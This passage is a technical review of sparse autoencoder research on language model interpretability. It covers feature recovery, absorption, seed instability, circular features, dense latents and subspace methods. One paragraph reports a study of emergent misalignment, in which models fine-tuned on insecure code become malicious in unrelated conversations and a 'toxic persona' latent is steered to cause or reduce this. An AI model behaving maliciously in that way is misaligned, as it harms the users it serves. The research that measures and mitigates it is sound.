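Researchers don't know a language model's true features, but they can choose the features of artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the true features, and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents, of which 20 were active on average, so the SAEs matched the data's number of features and sparsity.

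When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained 71% of the variance in this version, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

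The test is demanding, with 32 features per dimension, and it leaves out the correlations between features that real text produces. Still, it shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee correct directions. It also suggests that a subspace built from latents is most likely to miss rare concepts.

### Splitting and absorption

A general latent can also split into more specific ones, or fail to fire on some of its inputs because a specific latent fires instead, which is called absorption. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), David Chanin and colleagues measured both effects using the first letter of each word, for which the correct answer is always known.

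One test for feature splitting trains a classifier on only the k latents that best predict whether a word begins with a given letter. The letter counts as split if going from one latent to two raises the classifier's F1 score, which combines false positives and misses, by more than a set threshold. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, adding a second latent raised the score sharply for "L" but hardly changed it for "N". Absorption is measured by finding words that begin with a letter but don't activate that letter's latents. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs, and absorption was more common in SAEs that were both wider and sparser.

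Setting an SAE latent to zero can fail to remove the information that the latent appears to represent. Suppose that on the word "lion" the model writes a direction g for "begins with L" and, at right angles to it, a direction s for everything else about lions. An SAE could represent g + s with a single "lion" latent and leave its "begins with L" latent inactive. Setting the "begins with L" latent to zero then changes nothing on "lion", and the information about the first letter remains. Projecting g out of the activation removes it on "lion" and on every other word.

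Even when a latent doesn't activate on some cases of a concept, its decoder direction can still be right for that concept. A linear subspace built from decoder directions can thus avoid the problem of missed cases. Researchers who only switch latents off, or count how often they are active, don't get this benefit.

### The effect of dictionary size

If SAEs found a model's basic units, a larger dictionary would add missing units and leave the others unchanged. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken down further.

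SAE stitching inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some latents improve the reconstruction when added, because they carry information the smaller SAE was missing. These "novel" latents tend to have no close match in the smaller SAE (for GPT-2, a maximum cosine similarity below about 0.7). Others make the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already represents the same information and adding them duplicates it. They improve the reconstruction only if they replace the latents they resemble.

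Some of the replacement latents resembled several smaller-dictionary latents at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A larger SAE can have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates one latent instead of two. The sparsity penalty favours this even though "blue square" is no more basic than "blue". To find such compounds in real SAEs, the researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It broke down a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

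In this example, the two SAEs would lead to different conclusions about what "the blue subspace" does. With the six-latent SAE, removing everything labelled "blue" removes one direction. With the nine-latent SAE, it removes the span of three latents, blue + circle, blue + square and blue + triangle. This span contains differences such as circle − square, so projecting it out makes a red circle and a red square identical, and an experiment meant to remove colour also removes shape. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one to suit the task.

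### The effect of the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the output of an MLP block in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They called a latent shared if matching by encoder row and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

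SAEs trained on the same model and data can learn different features if their weights are initialized with different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on a Pythia model with different seeds shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

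Many unmatched latents were hard to describe, but some were easy. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases (description score 0.87), while its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to something unrelated. A single training run therefore misses concepts that another run would find.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

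The unstable latents had less effect on the model. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. Descriptions of unstable latents also tended to be about spelling, and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

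Unstable latents may also be different descriptions of the same subspace. Suppose one SAE learns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) and (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67). No cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so none of the latents match, but both sets span the same three dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect with artificial data in which 80 features had their own directions and 20 shared a plane. SAEs reliably found the 80, while each of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

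In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also accounted for most of the spread among another SAE's unstable latents. This supports reporting subspaces rather than individual latents. But the unstable latents occupied the equivalent of about 60% of the stream's dimensions, or more than 450 of 768, and two random subspaces that large would also overlap heavily. The finding doesn't guarantee that five or ten latents chosen from one SAE span a small subspace that another run would reproduce. Researchers can check this by repeating the selection on an SAE trained with a different seed.

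Some of the instability comes from the SAE design:

| Design | Average active latents | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 0.3% | 81% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 3.4% | 62% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.89 | 9.7% | 52% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 9.8% | 52% |

More training made TopK SAEs more stable only up to a point, and about 8% of their latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Collecting the latents from several runs, keeping those that reappeared most often, and briefly training a new SAE starting from them gave a more stable dictionary with almost the same explained variance.

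### Features in untrained models

A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, so any concept an SAE seems to find there comes from the text or the method. In 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on such networks and found that automated interpretability scores did not distinguish these SAEs from ones trained on trained models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a similar result with their transformer with shuffled weights.

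*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) lists SAEs among several interpretability methods that can produce plausible explanations of random networks. It compares such results to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They found regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because the standard analysis hadn't corrected for the number of places tested.

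Reproducibility is a better test than plausibility of whether a feature is the model's own. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents could still get high description scores. A set of latents with convincing labels is therefore weak evidence that a subspace is the model's own. It is stronger evidence if the same subspace reappears in new SAEs of the trained model but not in SAEs of an untrained one.

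### Dictionaries frozen at random

Researchers can test the role of the model's activations by using an untrained model, and the role of the SAE's dictionary by leaving parts of the SAE random. Korznikov and colleagues trained four versions of an SAE with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The first was an ordinary SAE. The second kept its decoder directions at their random starting values. The third, called "soft-frozen", let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine with the starting direction at 0.8 or above. The fourth kept its encoder rows random and trained only the thresholds and the decoder.

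Two of the tests concern what the latents can do. In sparse probing, a classifier has to recognise a concept, such as a person's profession, from the one or five most relevant latents. In causal editing, a researcher replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", aiming to change the country that the model names without changing other facts about the city. The results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active latents were:

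| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder soft-frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Random guessing would score 0.5 on probing. Descriptions of the soft-frozen SAE's latents were also almost as accurate as those of the trained SAE's latents (0.88 compared with 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen versions "match" fully trained SAEs, so good scores on these tests don't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

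That conclusion is a little too strong. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing. The soft-frozen dictionary is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along a direction chosen by training. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 is far above chance and lets training change the dictionary substantially. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68, but even this minimum allows a learned component of 0.31.

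The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and their probing scores are still surprisingly high. This is partly because, among tens of thousands of latents, some will track almost any concept by chance. The same problem arises when a researcher searches a dictionary for the latents that best predict a concept and calls their span the concept's subspace. Running the same search on a frozen dictionary shows how good a subspace the search alone can produce. Korznikov and colleagues consider whether groups of latents might be meaningful even if individual latents aren't, and point out that with five latents the trained SAEs led the best frozen version by only 3–8%. But a classifier on five latents is a limited test of a group because it doesn't check whether the model uses the subspace they span.

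### Comparisons with simpler methods

An SAE's directions might be useful even if they aren't the model's own. Several groups tested this in 2025 by comparing SAEs with simpler methods on the same tasks.

AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tests whether a method can detect a given concept in a model's activations and steer the model's output towards it. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering. One of the best methods for detection was the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

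Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested SAE-based classifiers in conditions that should favour them, such as very few labelled examples or many wrong labels. A dictionary of ready-made concepts could help in these conditions by leaving the classifier less to learn. SAE-based classifiers outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing the most promising method each time brought no consistent improvement.

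Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests that were not in the training examples. A linear probe on the whole activation did better than classifiers built on SAE latents, and the team announced that it would deprioritize SAE research.

SAEBench, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, compares SAEs on eight measures. Better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve results on practical tasks. Matryoshka SAEs, for instance, reconstructed slightly less accurately than other designs but were much better at separating one concept from another.

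All these tests start with a concept the researcher has already named. If labelled examples of that concept exist, a probe or a difference in means is the obvious way to find a direction for it. Researchers should at least compare a subspace built from SAE latents with one built by either method.

### The case for using SAEs anyway

Defenders of SAEs reply that these tests measure the wrong thing. Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are good for discovering unknown concepts, though poor for acting on known ones. A probe needs labels, so it can find only concepts someone thought to look for, whereas an SAE produces a list of candidate concepts without labels.

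In another example from the same year, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to study emergent misalignment, in which models trained on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, sometimes become malicious in unrelated conversations. They compared SAE latents before and after such training. Among the latents whose activity had risen most, they found one associated with morally questionable characters, which they called a "toxic persona" latent. They then tested whether it contributed to the misalignment by intervening on the activations. Adding the latent's direction made a normal model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced the misalignment of an affected one.

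An SAE can find a useful latent even if its dictionary is neither unique nor complete. Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, and Leask and colleagues expect SAEs to remain useful even without canonical units.

Defenders can also point out that some of the failures depend on the SAE's design. An L1 penalty nearly eliminates unstable latents, and Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption. But so far no design does well on everything. The L1 penalty reduces accuracy, TopK SAEs were best at recovering artificial features but among the least stable in GPT-2, and Matryoshka SAEs missed most of the artificial features. The best evidence for SAEs may be that the stable latents carry most of the information GPT-2 needs for prediction. A researcher who builds a subspace from latents that recur across seeds has reason to think it reflects something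 about the model, but would need more evidence to show that it has a particular function.

### Back to single neurons

SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) challenged that premise. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the classic examples of polysemantic neurons in the image model InceptionV1, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both.

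Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's role grows from a starting point. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, and another 7% have two related jobs. He presents this as a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job. The *Media Monitor* summary also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch.

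In November, Goodfire published more detailed evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many small MLP blocks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because the comparison text is random, so a description that is much too broad would also pass. A harder test used descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated values undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

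The sparsity result depends on the size of the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 38% to 22%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Each neuron may be readable, but 286,000 are too many for a person to read to explain one token. An SAE describes the stream at one layer with perhaps a hundred latents, but this number isn't directly comparable because the neuron counts cover every layer.

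*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE latents. It finds that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, study what neurons write instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts.

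Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons' output vectors steered behaviour in open-weight models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAE latents had in the 2025 comparisons.

If most neurons do have a single function, there is one less argument for SAEs, but the residual stream still has superposition. Neurons greatly outnumber the stream's dimensions, so if they have different functions, their output directions must overlap, and someone who sees only the stream's vector still has to work out which neurons contributed to it. One advantage of using neurons to build a subspace is that their output directions are part of the model, so they don't change with an SAE's seed or dictionary size. But they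 cover only what the MLP blocks write to the stream, leaving out the attention heads and the embeddings. There are also enough neurons to span the whole stream many times over, so a researcher still has to choose a few and show that they work better than an equally careful choice among random directions.

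## What if a concept is not a single fixed direction?

An SAE latent's value sets how far the reconstruction moves along the latent's direction, but does not change that direction. This suits a concept that is present to some degree, such as legal language. It works less well for the day of the week or the hue of a colour, because their values form a cycle. A cycle is naturally represented as a circle, which needs two dimensions.

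### Covering a circle with latents

Suppose a concept's values lie on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE can represent each value with only one latent. If the angle between an activation and the latent's direction is θ, up to 90 degrees, the best possible reconstruction is a distance of sin θ from the activation. With N evenly spaced directions, an activation can be up to 180/N degrees from the nearest one.

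| Latents | Largest angle | Largest error | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45° | 0.71 | 82% |
| 8 | 22.5° | 0.38 | 95% |
| 16 | 11.3° | 0.20 | 98.7% |
| 32 | 5.6° | 0.10 | 99.7% |

Halving the largest error takes about twice as many latents. Each latent responds only to its own arc of the cycle, so someone reading the labels would see 32 narrow concepts instead of one broad one.

If two latents can be active together, three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane can reconstruct every point in that plane exactly, because each point is a non-negative weighted sum of its two nearest directions. But this requires two active latents, and neither value means much without the other.

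### Circles for days and months

Two ordinary features can together produce a flat cloud of activations, so such a cloud doesn't prove that a concept needs two dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a location, and directions for different dog breeds would never be active together.

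Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so two scores measure how nearly each one holds. The separability index is based on how much knowing one coordinate narrows down the other. This is measured with the points rotated to many different angles, and the index is the lowest value found. On a circle, knowing the horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible vertical ones, whatever the rotation, so the index stays well above zero. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a straight line. A high share suggests that one part is often absent. A circle scores low.

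To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Among 1,000 groups ranked by the two scores together, the days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. Principal components are directions ordered by how much the points vary along them, and the circles lay in the second and third. The first mostly tracked intensity, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

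They then tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to complete prompts like "Two days from Monday is". They moved Monday's activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The plane therefore carries most of the information about the starting day that later layers use, at least for this task.

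### What the model does with the circle

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions using ordinary addition, rather than, for example, rotating Monday's position two-sevenths of the way round the circle of weekdays to add two days. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they patched the relevant subspace from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Patching from months into addition made it output the expected sum or, oddly, the sum plus 100 in over 60% of cases. At the position where the model gives its answer, information about the answer appeared by layer 18, but they could not reliably find a circle of months until layers 22–25.

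The addition does use circles, but with periods such as 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12. On the circle with period 10, for example, 14 and 24 share a position. Zeroing just 28 neurons that write to these features cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. These results are compatible with the earlier intervention, which changed the day the model started from. Any method would give a different answer from a different starting day, so the intervention could not show which method the model used.

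Positions between the days on the circle may not mean anything either. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moved Mistral's activation for Monday towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous scale of time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44–60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by at most about a minute. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

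Their results suggest that the days of the week are represented as seven separate states arranged in a circle. If so, an SAE with one latent per day would describe the states well, though its labels would not show their order. But days have distinct names, so a concept that varies continuously, such as colour, may behave differently.

### Why latents split, and an alternative

The circle example extends to higher dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider a feature that varies freely within some region of a d-dimensional subspace, for which the SAE can use at most k latents at once. If k is smaller than d, keeping every error below ε requires at least

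C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

latents, where t is the activation's length and C doesn't depend on ε. For a circle and one active latent, the exponent is 1, which matches the doubling in the table. For a six-dimensional feature and one active latent it is 5, so halving the error multiplies this minimum by 32. Once k reaches d, d latents are enough.

An SAE with 64 active latents has enough to use two for a circle, so this result doesn't show that real SAEs must split features. Dalili and Mahdavi's second argument applies even when there are enough active latents, but only to SAEs with an L1 penalty. Take the activation (1, 1), latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a loss of half the squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the latents' values. The loss is lowest, at 0.19, when both values are 0.9. A third latent along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), can represent the activation alone with a value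 of 1.31, which lowers the loss to about 0.14. The diagonal is already in the span of the first two directions, but using it reduces the L1 penalty from 0.18 to about 0.13.

They prove that, for activations spread evenly over a sphere in the feature's subspace, adding any other direction in that subspace to a set of perpendicular ones lowers the average loss if the penalty is small enough. The proof assumes the best possible latent values for every activation, which a trained encoder may not find. It also doesn't show that TopK training splits features. In a TopK experiment on artificial data, when they cut the number of active latents from 64 to 32, the number of latents that accounted for 90% of a 16-dimensional feature's reconstruction rose from about 32 to 647. For four-dimensional features, that number stayed near 8.

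Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, SASA (Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders), replaces single latents with groups of r directions. The encoder computes r numbers for each group, p = Eh, where h is the activation and E is the group's encoder matrix. A gate keeps the s groups with the longest vectors p and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining p by its group's decoder matrix D and adds the results. Sparsity limits only the number of active groups, so a group can use several coordinates and still count once. A separate penalty on the sum of the singular values of DE shrinks unneeded directions within a group. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution keeps the whole feature in one group that spans the feature's subspace, provided the group is wide enough and the penalty is small.

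SASA was compared with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on GPT-2. Each had 24,576 decoder directions. SASA arranged its directions in 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active per token.

| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption of first-letter features | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption of concept families, such as weekdays | 23.9% | 46.4% |
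| Accuracy at identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of automated descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The result for concept families is partly due to the scoring, which counts a whole group's contribution for SASA but scores ordinary latents one by one. With groups of two instead of six, absorption for families rose to 43.4%. Identifying which member of a family a text mentions, such as which weekday, is a fairer test because every method could use up to six directions.

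In Mistral 7B, SASA's groups also affected the model's output. On prompts that called for a month name, removing the subspace of a group selected for the concept of months cut the total probability of month names from 86% to 41%. Removing the subspaces of control groups left it at about 85% or more.

### Dense latents

The coordinates within a SASA group can be negative, whereas an ordinary latent's value cannot. An ordinary SAE therefore needs two latents even for a straight line if the model uses both positive and negative values along it. If the component along u ranges from −3 to 3, one latent with direction u can cover the positive values and another with direction −u can cover the negative ones, so one of the two will be active on almost every token.

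This helps explain dense latents, which Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) define in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* as latents active on more than 10% of tokens. Such latents could be a training failure, since SAEs are supposed to be sparse. To look for antipodal (opposite) pairs, the researchers multiplied the cosine between two latents' encoder rows by the cosine between their decoder directions, and scored each latent by its highest product with any other latent. If two latents have opposite encoder rows and opposite decoder directions, the product is close to 1. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Near-identical latents would also score highly, but the researchers found no such pairs.

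They then tested whether dense latents come from the activations or from SAE training. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Removing a subspace spanned by the same number of non-dense latents did not have this effect. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. These findings suggest that dense latents reflect something in the residual stream.

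Each dense latent may not have a function of its own, because dense latents are often active together and an SAE could span the right subspace with the wrong individual directions. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of them. Of those they explained, some tracked the position in a sentence or paragraph, and some promoted next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One pair helped regulate how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

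Other pairs seemed to change meaning with the text. In one passage, a pair distinguished facts about a casino from its search for a buyer, while in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Steering along such directions pushed the model's continuation towards the topic that the latent had tracked in that passage. Sun and colleagues used a language model to match each continuation to the latent whose examples it resembled. For the best pairs, the match was unclear in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, but in 53–80% when they came from other passages. The direction may work like a temporary label for the current topic, though the researchers could not rule out a general meaning too abstract to name.

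### Concepts that persist over time

An ordinary SAE encodes each token separately, which is a drawback if a direction's meaning depends on the surrounding text. *Priors in Time* traces this to the training loss, which sums a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty over tokens. In Bayesian terms, summing separate penalties is equivalent to assuming that the codes at different tokens are independent under the prior. A passage about Harry Potter would then not make wizard-related features any more likely at the next token.

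Activations in real models are far from independent. In the paper, projecting each activation onto the span of up to 100 preceding ones explained up to about 80% of its variance. The number of dimensions along which activations vary also grew with position in the text, which TopK can't reflect because its number of active latents is fixed. An independent prior still allows correlated codes. The same latent can be active on two neighbouring activations that share a component, but the loss doesn't favour this continuity.

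Temporal Feature Analysis, the paper's alternative, splits the activation at token t into a predictable part and a new part:

x_t = D z_p + D z_n

An attention layer first combines information from the earlier activations, guided by the current one, to produce the predictable code z_p. The method then subtracts D z_p from x_t and passes the remainder through a TopK or BatchTopK encoder to get the new code, z_n. Both codes use the same dictionary D, but only z_n has to be sparse. Training minimises the squared error of the combined reconstruction.

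On web text in Gemma 2 2B, the method explained 79% of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 17% of the variance on its own, while the new part explained 66%. In short stories, the predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predictable codes grouped the words according to the correct reading, while SAE codes followed the misleading one. Some of the predictable codes' smoothness comes from the design, because a combination of many past activations tends to change slowly.

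An intervention gave more direct but limited evidence that the model uses what the predictable part represents. The model read a long random walk through a network of nine words and learned which words were neighbours. For four of the nine words, replacing the predictable code with that of another word changed the model's next-word predictions as the network implied. Replacing any of the other codes did not have this effect for any word.

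### When to work with groups of latents

A single latent may be enough for a property that is either present or absent. A group is a better unit when several latents respond to neighbouring values of one variable, when two point in opposite directions, or when removing any one of them leaves a behaviour intact. These cases are common in practice. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and looked at concepts whose values form curves or surfaces, such as years, colours and temperatures. In all five, each concept was covered by many overlapping latents that responded to different parts of it, rather than by a compact group. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade, so a label such as "years ending in 7" would describe only part of the representation.

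Similarity between decoder directions is an unreliable way to tell which latents belong together, because two directions a quarter of the way round the same circle from each other have a cosine of zero. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping latents. The clearest groups came from how often latents were active together, and from a statistical model that estimates how each latent's activity affects another's once the rest are accounted for. In this model, a strong negative link is also evidence that two latents belong together. For example, latents for Monday and Tuesday may rarely be active on the same token because they represent alternative values of one concept. The comparison covered only three latents for each of three concepts.

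A group can have many more latents than the number of dimensions needed to represent its concept. The 32 latents in the circle example span only a plane, so projecting out that plane removes the whole concept. In trained SAEs, the directions fit a small subspace less exactly. Dalili and Mahdavi grouped similar decoder directions in a released GPT-2 SAE and found that the median group had about 2.2 times as many latents as the dimensions needed to capture 80% of its variance. Projecting out everything such a group spans may therefore also remove other information, just as removing "blue" could remove shape.

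A group can also be too broad. One SASA group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, so removing its whole subspace could not show what the model uses months for.

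## How is a shared subspace found?

Each group in the last section represented a single concept. Claims about how a model works as a whole usually concern a subspace that several of its parts share, and "shared" can mean at least four things.

| Shared by | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Several tasks | Searches on each task separately find similar subspaces, and a value copied from one task has the predicted effect in another |
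| Several layers | The same information is present at each layer, even if its directions change, and later layers use what earlier ones wrote |
| Several models | Each model, run alone, represents the same property on the same texts |
| Many components | The input weights of many heads and neurons pick out the subspace, and changing it changes what they compute |

A global workspace would have to be shared in the last sense, because many processes must draw on it. The first check uses the model's weights. Suppose the columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and W is the matrix through which a head reads the stream. Dividing the sum of the squared entries of WB by the same sum for W gives the share of the head's reading weight that falls in the subspace. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025)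 proposes using weights to map which heads read from and write to each subspace. But a large share shows only that a head can read the subspace, so the claim that the subspace is shared also needs support from an intervention.

### Contrasting pairs of prompts

The simplest way to find a subspace starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a harmful request and a similar harmless one. Averaging the differences between the paired activations gives a single direction, the difference in means. To look for a subspace common to several tasks, researchers can stack the tasks' differences in means as the rows of a matrix and apply singular value decomposition (SVD). The first k directions it returns span the k-dimensional subspace that retains the largest share of the rows' total squared length.

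The method assumes that the prompts in each pair differ only in the intended respect, and that large differences matter more than small ones. It doesn't use the model's output. The result depends on whether researchers first centre the rows by subtracting their average. If two tasks have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), SVD without centring returns (1, 0) first, which accounts for 18 of the total squared length of 20. Centring removes this shared direction and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so SVD returns (0, 1) first.

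In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) applied SVD to centred differences between individual pairs of prompts to study why models refuse requests in five categories, such as harmful requests and requests that infringe copyright. The categories' subspaces overlapped heavily at first, largely because all of them included the decision to refuse or comply. The researchers then removed the two directions that best tracked the difference between the log-probabilities of refusing and complying. The remaining overlaps ranged from low to high, but they still did not reliably predict how much removing one category's subspace would affect another category, since some pairs with high overlap affected each other weakly and some with low overlap did so strongly.

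### Grouping latents

With a trained SAE, researchers can look for subspaces without preparing pairs of prompts. They compute a similarity score for each pair of latents, cluster similar latents, and apply SVD to each cluster's decoder directions to get a basis.

Clustering by decoder angle groups latents that point in similar directions, so it assumes that the latents of one concept do so. Latents on a circle violate this assumption because they point in different directions. Sun and colleagues also found pairs of dense latents that point in opposite directions. Each pair has a cosine of −1, so a clustering method must use the absolute value of the cosine to keep the pair together.

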